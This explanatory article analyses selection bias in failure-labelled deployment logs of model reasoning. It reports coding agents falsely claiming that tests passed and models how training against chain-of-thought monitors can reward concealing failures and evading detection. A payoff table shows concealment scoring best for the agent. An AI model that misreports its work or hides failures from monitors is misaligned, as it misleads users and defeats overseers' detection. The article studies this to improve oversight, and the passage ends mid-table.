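# Selection bias in failure-labelled deployment logs of model reasoning

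## How a model's reasoning comes to be labelled a failure

Many language models write out intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. Companies that offer these models to the public record much of how people use them in *deployment logs*, which include users' prompts, reasoning traces, outputs, and calls to outside tools such as a search engine or a command line. Developers search these logs for failures, label the ones they find, and use the labelled records to train later models to behave more safely. But a failure gets a label only if someone or something notices it, so the labelled records may well be subject to *selection bias*, the error that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from all the cases that occur.

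A *detector* is anything that can lead to a failure label: a content filter, a user's complaint, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), a human reviewer, or a monitor (a second language model that checks the first one's work for misbehaviour). A *flagged trace* is one that at least one detector has marked as a possible failure. The *failure-labelled log* is the set of flagged traces that a developer keeps and labels as failures, for training or evaluation.

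The example used throughout is invented. A user asks a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf, to repair a function and run the test suite. The agent edits the function, never runs the tests, and reports that they all passed. Suppose this happens in two sessions, so that both users are given the same false assurance. In one session, the agent writes in its trace, roughly, that the suite is slow and it will just report a pass. A monitor detects this line and flags the session. In the other, the trace covers only the function, not the tests, and no detector responds.

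Real agents do misreport their work, though seldom so blatantly. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sorted 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them. Of these, 235 overstated what real work had achieved, and only 13 misstated an action, such as whether or when it took place. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested fourteen coding-agent set-ups on eighteen short jobs each. Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI had five such runs and Anthropic's Claude Code had two, while most set-ups had none.

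### The four gates

A trace can serve as a training example of failure only if the developer has retained it and is free to use it, a detector flags it, a reviewer confirms the flag, and someone selects it for training.

Consent and product line mostly determine which conversations pass the first gate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tried to forecast a new model's misbehaviour by having it answer prompts from old conversations. They used data only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with it, and left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other firms build on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because the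 processing pipeline could not handle them. If the two invented sessions had run on Codex, neither would have entered this main sample, whatever its trace contained. A separate experiment covered about 120,000 Codex sessions, all from OpenAI's own staff.

These exclusions resemble the companies' ordinary terms. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT or Codex unless they opt out, but by default does not train on business or API traffic. Anthropic lets consumers choose whether their chats are used to improve its models, and excludes Incognito chats even for users who agree, according to the consumer version of its *Is my data used for model training?* The commercial version of that article rules out training on business and API traffic by default. Individuals' sessions are therefore more likely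 than businesses' to reach a training set.

The gates are also not fully independent, since a flag can itself make a conversation eligible for use. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic can use conversations flagged for safety review without the user's permission, and one purpose it names is training models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. A false test report is unlikely to be flagged this way, since the user has broken no rule. Flags also affect storage times. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted consumer conversation from its back-end systems within 30 days. If automated systems flag a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven.

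Whether a failure gets labelled depends on which detectors are running and what each can detect. A content filter won't flag a false test report, because the report contains nothing offensive. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may catch it if the reasoning mentions skipping the tests. Users record only some of the failures they notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions and counted a failure only where the developer corrected the agent or objected in the log. Their count therefore omits cases where a developer found that the tests failed and fixed the code by hand without comment.

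The third gate exists because detectors also flag sessions in which nothing went wrong. Tang and colleagues used a language model to find 29,896 candidate failures. A second model pass rejected nearly half of these, leaving 16,118. In some of the rejected cases, the agent had been blamed for conduct that no developer had complained about, and in others on the basis of files missing from the log. Two human experts then read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. Review can also lose real failures, because a failure that leaves thin records is harder to confirm even after someone has objected to it. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims, all of which the agents had conceded, but 56 stayed unresolved because the surviving records were not enough to establish the state of the work.

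Less is publicly known about the fourth gate. A developer may prefer severe cases, discard near-duplicates, or keep only the failures for which someone can write a correct version. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set is one visible result of such selection. It contains prompts from real traffic that had previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI now uses the set for evaluation, and Williams and colleagues used it as a baseline.

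### Labels for words and labels for conduct

The monitor in the example flagged a sentence in a trace. If it had instead compared the agent's final message with the list of commands the agent had run, it would have flagged both sessions. A label can be based on the text of the trace or on what the model did, and that choice determines which failures can be labelled.

Williams and colleagues tracked categories of both sorts. "Misrepresenting Work Completion" means claiming to have completed a task without having done so, which covers both sessions. "Fabricated Facts" means presenting something as true although the chain of thought indicates that it is not. Under that definition, a false statement does not count unless the chain of thought indicates that it is false, however good the detector. Even the labels for conduct may depend on the text, because the graders (themselves language models)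 received the full reasoning trace for every category of misaligned behaviour, and a false report is easier to recognise when the trace reveals it.

Parikh avoided this dependence by comparing the agent's messages with a record of its commands and file changes. This method needs a complete record and can detect only conduct that the record captures. In 25 of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified, an agent announced an unproven cause for a bug. Such an agent may have run every command it reported, so the comparison could miss the failure.

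Labels based on the text of a model's reasoning can also mark a successful session as a failure. If an agent considers skipping the test suite but then runs it, a monitor that reads the trace may flag the session even though the user got what the agent's report described.

### Recall and false positives

That last case is a *false positive*, a flag where no failure occurred. A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its *recall*, or true positive rate, is the share of real failures that it flags. Developers usually raise recall by lowering the threshold for a flag, which also produces more false positives. Each false positive takes up a reviewer's time, so developers have a reason to keep the threshold high.

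A monitor's overall recall can hide large differences between types of failure. Suppose an agent falsely reports passing tests in 100 sessions and mentions the skipped tests in its trace in 60 of them. The monitor flags 54 of those 60 and, by luck, 2 of the other 40. Its overall recall is 56%, but it is 90% for the failures mentioned in the trace and 5% for the rest. Recall also depends on the detector's instructions. In one test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them and 87% when given a detailed procedure.

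### What developers do with the labelled set

The simplest use is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Someone takes the failed session and writes a corrected trace, in which the agent notices that it has not run the tests and either runs them or admits the omission. Published safety datasets have a similar form. *AdvChain* (2025) describes the usual example as a harmful prompt, a chain of reasoning that identifies the risk, and a safe answer, typically a refusal. Those examples are curated demonstrations, as are the datasets that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists under the same heading. They therefore provide more evidence about the training method than about bias in a log.

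A developer can also build *preference pairs*, two answers to one prompt with a mark on the better one. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up such a scheme with an automatic lie detector. Cheap labellers compare a truthful answer with a deceptive one and tend to prefer the deceptive one, because they do not know that it is false. If the detector fires, the pair goes to an expensive labeller who can tell. The experimenters simulated both kinds of labeller by assigning a score *R* to each answer: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, −1 for a detected lie. The probability that the truthful answer wins is then

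P(truth preferred) = exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>)).

An undetected lie is preferred to the truth about 73% of the time. The formula gives about 12% for a detected lie, although the paper puts it at 5%. With either figure, detecting the lie reverses the preference.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure rates each one, and training makes highly rated kinds of attempt more likely. A flag can enter here as a penalty. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a monitor that reads a model's reasoning during coding tasks. The researchers then built the monitor's verdict into the reward. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also rewards safe reasoning directly, and reports steadier gains than from supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The detector does not have to run during this training. Cundy and Gleave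 used theirs only to label the data, then trained a separate *reward model* to predict the scores, so the detector's misses also went into the reward.

Finally, developers can train new detectors on flagged traces, as Anthropic's terms allow for flagged conversations. These detectors learn from the failures that earlier detectors could find. Yang and colleagues similarly built their detailed procedure from patterns in cases that users had challenged.

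Developers often treat traces that no detector flagged as good examples, or at least as acceptable ones. Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned their models on the preferred answer from each pair before any further training, and where the detector had missed a lie, the preferred answer was usually the lie. In the invented example, the session with the silent trace looks like a success because the user asked for a repair and passing tests, and the agent reported both.

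It also matters whether the model's current behaviour feeds back into the data. *Off-policy* training uses a fixed set of outputs collected earlier, such as an archive of labelled logs. *On-policy* training uses outputs that the current model generates, which are scored as it learns. Cundy and Gleave compared an off-policy method, direct preference optimization (DPO), with an on-policy one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO adjusts the model to a stored set of preference pairs. GRPO has the model generate several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average, so the model can find ways of scoring well that are not in the dataset.

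### Three possible results

Training on the failure-labelled log can have three outcomes. In *avoidance*, the outcome the developer wants, the agent stops making false test reports, whether or not anyone would have caught them. In a *narrow fix*, the labelled kind of failure becomes rarer and the unlabelled kind stays as common as before. In *evasion*, the agent keeps making false reports in a form the detector misses, for instance by leaving the skipped tests out of its reasoning. The table continues the invented figures, with the monitor's recall held at 90% and 5%.

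| | False reports, trace mentions skipped tests | False reports, trace silent | All false reports | Flags from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 100 | 56 |
| Avoidance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow fix | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Evasion | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

All three look like successes by the monitor's count. A developer can tell them apart only with a check that does not depend on the flag, such as comparing reports with command records or running a *random audit*, which reviews a randomly chosen share of the traces that no detector flagged. This kind of evasion also damages *monitorability*, which is how well a reader of the reasoning trace can predict or detect what the model does.

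Two claims about failure-labelled logs need to be tested in different ways. The first is that the labelled set misrepresents the failures that occur. Testing this requires a sample of traffic chosen without regard to flags. The second is that training on the set may teach a model to avoid being caught instead of avoiding the harm. Testing this requires counting unflagged failures before and after training. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, since a model trained on a lopsided sample of false test reports might still learn to stop making them in general.

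## What a record of caught failures says about all failures

If most entries in a failure-labelled log are of one kind, a developer may conclude that most failures are of that kind. This follows only if the detector catches every kind equally well. Suppose that kind *k* makes up a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of all failures, and that the detector has recall *r*<sub>k</sub> for it. Out of *N* failures, *N* × *p*<sub>k</sub> are of kind *k*, and the detector catches *N* × *p*<sub>k</sub> × *r*<sub>k</sub> of those. Dividing by the total catch gives the share of kind *k* in the labelled set:

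*q*<sub>k</sub> = *p*<sub>k</sub> *r*<sub>k</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub>,

where the sum runs over all kinds. *N* has cancelled, so collecting more traffic does not help: ten times as many traces yield about ten times as many labelled failures, in the same wrong proportions. The overall level of recall cancels too. A detector that catches 5% of every kind leaves a small log with the right proportions, whereas one that catches 90% of some kinds and 2% of others leaves a larger log with the wrong ones.

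### A worked example

Suppose a developer stores 100,000 traces, of which 1,000 are failures (these numbers are again invented). Of the failures, 300 are *open*, meaning that the agent states the failure outright in the trace, as when the coding agent writes that it will just report a pass. Another 500 are *partly visible*, as when the agent remarks that the test suite is slow and then moves on. The last 200 are *concealed*, meaning that the trace contains almost no sign of the failure. A concealed failure need not be deliberate, since the agent may have lost track of whether it ran the tests.

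| Kind of failure | Number | Recall | Caught | Missed | Share of all failures | Share of labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 300 | 0.90 | 270 | 30 | 30% | 57% |
| Partly visible | 500 | 0.40 | 200 | 300 | 50% | 42% |
| Concealed | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 196 | 20% | 0.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.474 | 474 | 526 | 100% | 100% |

Concealed failures make up a fifth of all failures but less than 1% of the labelled set. The traffic contains three open failures for every two concealed ones, while the log contains 135 for every two. More failures go unlabelled (526) than get a label (474). Most of the unlabelled failures are partly visible, so a developer who wanted to reduce their number would do better to start with those, even though concealed failures are rarer in the log.

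The detector also flags 495 of the 99,000 harmless traces, a false positive rate of 0.5%. Even with this low rate, only about half (49%) of its 969 flags are correct, because harmless traces outnumber failures by 99 to 1. Reviewers can discard the false flags, which is why the table counts only real failures. But they cannot add back failures that no detector flagged, and they may mistakenly discard some real failures that were flagged. Strictly, then, *r*<sub>k</sub> in the formula is the combined recall of the detector and the reviewers.

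The 99,031 unflagged traces contain 196 of the 200 concealed failures, although their overall failure rate of only 0.5% makes them look like a good source of examples to imitate. Screening has cut the rate of open failures from 300 per 100,000 traces to about 30, but the rate of concealed failures only from 200 to 198. If the developer uses the unflagged traces as good examples, training presents 196 concealed failures as good conduct and only 4 as bad.

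### Older versions of the problem

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models. In bail decisions, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, named the general case, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, so the observed cases are not a random sample of the population. The problem still arises in evaluating AI systems that assist with human decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision process that the new system is meant to improve.

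A model trained on selective labels estimates something narrower than its users suppose. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the difference in symbols. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the recorded facts of a case, and *D* = 1 the decision that reveals the outcome. The user wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), but training yields P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1). In deployment logs, a classifier trained on reviewed flags therefore learns which flagged traces are real failures, not which of all traces are failures.

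Testing on more labelled cases may not expose the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline. The data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for referrals that a call worker chose to investigate. In one version of the data, they set the labels so that the confidently dismissed cases were harmless. A model trained on the investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, and its score on the investigated cases did not reveal this.

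In medicine the problem is called *verification bias*. Doctors usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients whose screening test looked abnormal, so they know little about the disease in everyone else. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Scans look abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of the 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

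That figure is far too high. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that applies each group's biopsy results to the whole group. This gives about 67 cancers in the abnormal group (two-thirds of it) and 50 in the normal group (one-eighth of it). The scan found 67 of these roughly 117 cancers, a recall of 57%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias of this kind that the investigators had not recognised.

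A developer who reviews only flagged traces has less information than these doctors, who at least had 40 biopsies from the normal group. The developer knows only about the failures that the detector caught, so the naive estimate of recall is 100% for any detector.

### Learning from positives alone

Unlike a hospital's records, which include negative biopsy results, the failure-labelled log holds only confirmed failures. The traces outside it are a mixture of harmless ones and failures that no one caught. Learning from such data is called *positive-unlabelled learning*.

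Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed what one can recover under a strong assumption. Let *y* = 1 if a trace is a failure, *s* = 1 if it has a label, and *x* be its recorded features. The assumption, "selected completely at random", is that every failure has the same chance *c* of getting a label, whatever its features. A trace has a label only if it is a failure and someone caught it, so P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(*y* = 1 | *x*). It follows that

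P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *x*) / *c*.

So a developer could train a model to predict labels, then divide its output by *c* to get the probability of failure. Elkan and Noto also showed how to estimate *c* from the data. In a simulation with 20% of the positive cases labelled, they estimated *c* at 0.1928.

In the worked example, *c* would be 0.474, the overall recall. Dividing each count in the log by 0.474 gives about 570 open failures, 422 partly visible ones and 8 concealed ones. The total of 1,000 is correct, but the composition is as wrong as before, with 8 concealed failures instead of 200. A developer who checked only the total would think the correction had worked.

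Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) argue in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that real data often violate this assumption, because the labelled cases may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive. A medical record lists a disease only if the patient went to a doctor, which depends partly on how bad the symptoms were. The paper replaces the constant *c* with a *propensity score*, *e*(*x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*), the chance that a failure with features *x* gets a label. Under its weaker assumption, "selected at random", this chance may depend only on a case's recorded features.

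These terms echo older ones used for missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* traces the three usual categories to that work. Data are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of being missing, *missing at random* if the chance depends only on recorded information, and *missing not at random* otherwise. Bekker and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, all positive-unlabelled data are missing not at random, because only positive cases can be labelled, and whether a case is positive is what the analyst is trying to find out.

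Different detectors come close to meeting different assumptions. An automated monitor that reads only the stored trace bases its flags on recorded information. A user's complaint may depend on whether the user later ran the tests by hand, which the log may not show. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) treats selection that depends on unrecorded variables as a case where modelling is impossible unless those variables become available.

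### Repairing the sample by weighting

A developer who knows the propensities can correct for the selection bias by counting each caught failure 1/*e* times, where *e* is its labelling probability. For each such failure, we expect 1/*e* failures in the traffic, of which 1/*e* − 1 escaped. In the example, an open failure gets a weight of 1/0.9, a partly visible one 2.5 and a concealed one 50. The weighted counts are 270/0.9 = 300, 200/0.4 = 500 and 4/0.02 = 200, which match the true numbers.

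This corrects the labelled set, but the missed failures are still in the unlabelled set, where they are counted as harmless. To correct for them, Bekker and colleagues add a second copy of each caught failure, marked harmless, with the negative weight 1 − 1/*e*. That weight is −49 for a concealed failure, so four such copies subtract 196 from the harmless side, which is the number of concealed failures wrongly counted there.

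The proof that this works on average is short. Let *L*<sub>1</sub> be the model's training loss on a real failure if it is marked as a failure, and *L*<sub>0</sub> the loss if it is marked as harmless. With probability *e* the detector catches the failure, which then contributes (1/*e*)*L*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − 1/*e*)*L*<sub>0</sub>. With probability 1 − *e* it escapes and contributes *L*<sub>0</sub>. The expected contribution is

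*e* × [(1/*e*)*L*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − 1/*e*)*L*<sub>0</sub>] + (1 − *e*)*L*<sub>0</sub> = *L*<sub>1</sub>,

the same as if someone had labelled every failure correctly.

The repair works only under three conditions. The developer must know the recall for every kind of failure. That recall must be above zero, since no weight can make up for a kind that never appears. And whether a failure is caught must depend only on what the log records. If the weights are set by kind, as here, the caught failures of each kind must be like a random sample of all failures of that kind.

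### Why weighting breaks down for concealed failures

Concealed failures make all of these conditions harder to meet, and the estimate of their number would be imprecise even if the conditions held. The number caught will vary by chance around 4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Each one caught counts as 50, so the estimate of 200 has a standard deviation of about 99. In roughly one log in eleven, the detector would catch one concealed failure or none, and the developer would estimate at most 50. For open failures, the same calculation gives an estimate of 300 with a standard deviation of about 6.

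Errors in the assumed recall distort the estimate similarly. If the developer believes that recall for concealed failures is 0.01 when it is really 0.02, the estimate doubles to 400. Raising the assumed recall for open failures by the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.91, only changes the estimate from 300 to 297. Bekker and colleagues show that the bias for each failure is proportional to 1 − *e*/*ê*, where *e* is the true propensity (here, the recall) and *ê* is the assumed one. Guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, because *e*/*ê* grows without limit as *ê* approaches zero.

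The developer also has no obvious way to get the 0.02. One would expect four caught failures from 200 concealed failures with a recall of 0.02, but also from 5 with a recall of 0.8. Bekker and colleagues show more generally that if any case can have any propensity, a missing label may mean that the case was unlikely to be labelled or that it was unlikely to be positive, and the data cannot be used to tell which. They address this by assuming that the propensity depends on fewer features than the classification does. This assumption is doubtful for a monitor that reads reasoning traces, since the monitor responds to largely the same text that makes a failure recognisable.

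Checking some unflagged traces, for instance through a random audit, would distinguish between the possibilities, but the estimates are unstable when failures are rare. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. The corrected recall was 57% with five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people and repeated the selection for biopsy five times. The corrected measure of the test's accuracy, whose true value was 0.75, ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. The published study that fared best in their re-analysis had 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 moved its corrected recall by only about three percentage points. In the worked example, 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged traces would contain about two concealed failures.

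An average recall of 0.02 may be misleading. A monitor that applies a fixed threshold, and always gives the same score to the same trace, catches a few concealed failures every time and never catches the rest, rather than catching each with a probability of 2%. The four that it caught presumably had something in common, such as a stray remark in the trace, and counting each of them 50 times gives 200 failures that share that feature. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe the same effect in medicine, where testing only patients with certain symptoms leaves gaps in the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it is rarely reasonable, under selective labels, to assume that every case has some chance of being labelled.

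Whether their remedy works depends on the field. They propose recording a type of case as negative when experts almost always dismiss it. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right. It would be badly wrong for concealed failures, which the detector consistently passes because it cannot detect them.

Using several detectors that differ in strictness may work better. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared human and machine decisions using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) formalise this idea in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. If cases go to judges at random, a defendant whom one judge detained might have been released by another, so differences between judges give information about the unseen outcomes. A developer could likewise assign traces at random to different monitors or reviewers. Every kind of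 case must still have some chance of being labelled, so the method would help with concealed failures only if at least one detector could recognise them. Even then, Chen and colleagues need a further assumption to get an exact answer, and without it they obtain only upper and lower bounds.

### Retraining a detector on its own catches

So far the detector has stayed the same. In practice, a developer may train the next detector on the labelled set, and the bias can then grow from one round to the next.

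Suppose that, for each kind of failure, 90% of the traces with its features are real failures, which is a generous assumption for the concealed kind. The developer trains a new detector on the log, with confirmed failures as positives and everything else as negatives. A detector that fits these data perfectly estimates the probability that a trace is labelled a confirmed failure, which is 0.9 times the old recall for that kind. Its score is 0.81 for traces that look like open failures, 0.36 for partly visible ones and 0.018 for concealed ones. If it flags everything that scores above 0.3, it catches all 800 failures of the first two kinds and none of the concealed ones.

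The new detector's real recall is 80%, but the developer measures 99%, because the detector finds 470 of the 474 failures in the old labelled set. Confirmed failures have also risen from 474 to 800, so the detector looks very successful by the developer's figures. If the developer retrains again, the scores for the first two kinds of failure will rise to 0.9, because every failure of those kinds now has a label. The score for the concealed kind will fall to zero, because no examples of it are left in the log. With a threshold of 0.5, the partly visible kind would have disappeared from the log as well.

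A real detector that is good at recognising false reports in general might still catch some concealed failures that its training data marked as harmless. But the same mechanism is known in other fields. Chang and Wiens study medical models whose developers count untested patients as healthy. Women get too few tests for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often, which would produce still fewer diagnoses for the next model to learn from. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, consider an institution that repeatedly retrains its decision rule on the outcomes that rule has revealed. A university, for instance, sees grades only for the students it admits. Drawing on earlier work, they hold that such a rule has to explore by giving every applicant some chance of admission, including those predicted to do badly.

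For a detector, the equivalent is to send some low-scoring traces to review. The developer sets the chance of review, so the weights for these traces are known. This removes one of the difficulties above, but the variance remains. Rateike and colleagues warn that weighting by the inverse of a small probability can make learning unstable, and they propose also using the unlabelled cases to learn what the data look like in general.

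### When a biased sample is good enough

A biased log may still be useful for training. A model might learn the general lesson from the failures that were caught, much as a person can learn not to lie from being corrected for a few clumsy lies.

This reply also has a statistical version. Selection that depends only on recorded features changes how often each kind of case appears in training, but not the right answer for each case. Chang and Wiens note that, under the assumptions of their model, training only on tested patients can in principle recover the true risk. Problems arise where tested cases are scarce or absent, because the model has to extrapolate there. Extrapolation works if the same rule holds there as where tested cases are common.

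For the coding agent, that means the open and concealed misreports must share a cause. If the agent misreports tests in both cases because it has learned that users like to hear that tests passed, correcting the 270 open cases might weaken the habit everywhere, and the shortage of concealed examples would hardly matter. But if the concealed cases occur because the agent mistakes an earlier test run for a current one late in a long session, training it not to lie would do little, since the error isn't deliberate. The log contains four examples of this second problem, and the "good" set contains 196.

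A medical study offers some support for the reply. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained models to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some forms of the condition show clearly on an ECG, while others may not show at all. Only an invasive test confirms the diagnosis, so labels exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. The study scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Models trained only on the visible forms scored between 0.68 and 0.71 among untested patients, so what they learned from a narrow and unrepresentative set of cases still held outside it.

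Models trained on a broad target, which mixed visible and invisible forms, did worse. They scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48, which is below chance, among the untested. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal ECG gets the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease, and a model that sees only ECGs learns to treat normal ones as a sign of disease. Similarly, if an unremarkable trace enters the log only when a user has discovered the failure by other means, a detector trained on user complaints might come to treat unremarkable traces as suspicious. Adding a few concealed failures to the training set may therefore not help if nothing in the trace distinguishes them.

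The study has limited relevance to language models. For untested patients, it used a major cardiac event within 30 days as an imperfect proxy for a missed diagnosis. Its models also only predicted an outcome, whereas safety training is meant to change the behaviour that produces failures. Training an ECG model on visible disease does not make the disease less visible, but training a language model on failures it states openly might either reduce those failures or only make the model stop stating them.

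## Why training on caught failures might teach concealment

Because a label requires both a failure and a detector that notices it, training that penalises labelled failures can succeed, by its own measure, in two ways. Suppose the coding agent makes a false test report in a share *f* of its sessions, the monitor has recall *r* for such reports, and each flag costs the agent a penalty *P* during reinforcement learning. Leaving false positives aside, the average penalty per session is

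*f* × *r* × *P*.

Halving either *f* or *r* halves this figure. Halving *f* also halves the number of users who get a false report, but halving *r* doesn't change that number.

An agent can avoid a penalty for caught failures by failing less or by hiding its failures, and nothing in the penalty steers it towards the first. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying is, as a training signal, no different from a penalty for getting caught lying, and predicts that an AI will learn not to get caught. The essay is mainly about a hypothetical AI that works somewhat as brains do. It extends the prediction to language models only if their competence comes to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning.

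Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In it he wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He did not say how large each part is. That depends on which change training can reach more easily. Neel Nanda writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps, usually takes the path of least resistance.

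An agent can learn concealment without intending to deceive. If its traces sometimes don't mention the tests it skipped, those sessions draw fewer penalties, and training makes such omissions more common.

### A model with three options

This example uses invented rewards to show when concealment benefits an agent most. The agent can do honest work, fail openly or fail and conceal it. Honest work earns 0. A false report earns more because it saves effort and pleases users who believe it. A concealed failure earns slightly less than an open one, on the assumption that leaving things out of the trace makes the agent a little worse at the rest of the job. Each flag subtracts 2 from the reward.

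| What the agent does | Gain over honest work | Recall | Expected penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Open failure | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | −0.80 |
| Concealed failure | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The penalty changes open failure from the option with the highest reward to the one with the lowest, so concealed failure then earns the most. Honest work earns more than concealed failure only if the expected penalty for concealment, 2 × *r*, exceeds the gain of 0.8, which requires a recall above 40%. This threshold applies to recall on concealed failures alone, so the earlier detector's overall recall of 47% doesn't show that it is met.

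Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for improving recall. Once the penalty *P* exceeds about 0.23, concealed failure has a higher expected reward than open failure, but honest work does not overtake concealed failure until *P* exceeds 0.8/0.02 = 40. Concealment is the best option anywhere between those values, so doubling the penalty from 2 to 4 does not change which option is best. False positives raise the required penalty further because they penalise honest work too. If the detector flags 0.5% of honest sessions, the penalty has to exceed 0.8/(0.02 − 0.005), or about 53. If it flags concealed failures no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough to make honest work the best option.

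The gain from failing matters as much as recall. If the scoring procedure runs the test suite itself and ignores the agent's claims, a false report earns nothing, so there is little reason to conceal one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has similarly argued that rewarding good-looking reasoning and rewarding results are each fairly safe alone, but that developers should not mix them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (a 2026 essay; CoT stands for "chain of thought") quotes his argument and adds that the balance may differ for other kinds of training signal.

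The other quantity is how much the agent loses by concealing a failure, which the table sets at 0.2. With a recall of 2%, this loss would have to exceed 0.96 for honest work to be the better choice. That is conceivable for some failures. According to the same essay, many dangerous kinds of subversion seem to need long chains of reasoning, which current models can hardly carry out without writing them down. An agent that has to write out its plan loses a lot by keeping the plan out of its trace. But skipping a test suite takes no planning, so the agent loses almost nothing by not mentioning it.

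### Concealment has to occur before training can reward it

The payoffs show which option is best for the agent, but not whether training will find it. Reinforcement learning can only raise or lower the probability of attempts that the model has made. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a literature review from 2026, reports a proof of this by Taufeeque and colleagues for policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. For an attempt *y*, such a method changes the weights in proportion to

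*A*(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y*),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model produces *y*, the symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights must move to raise it, and *A*(*y*) is how far the attempt's score lies above or below that of other attempts. The detector affects only *A*(*y*). Training therefore gets a number from the detector, with no indication of which change to the attempt would have fooled it. The proof concerns *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, but the review notes that the same is true of monitors that read reasoning, and that models have learned to fool those anyway.

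A rare behaviour becomes more common if it keeps scoring well. Developers often add a second penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Under this penalty, the best mix of behaviours gives each one a share proportional to its starting share multiplied by exp(*t* × its net reward), where *t* is the weight of the reward relative to the drift penalty. Suppose the agent starts with 90% honest sessions, 9.9% open failures and 0.1% concealed ones.

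| Pressure *t* | Honest | Open | Concealed | All failures | Caught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
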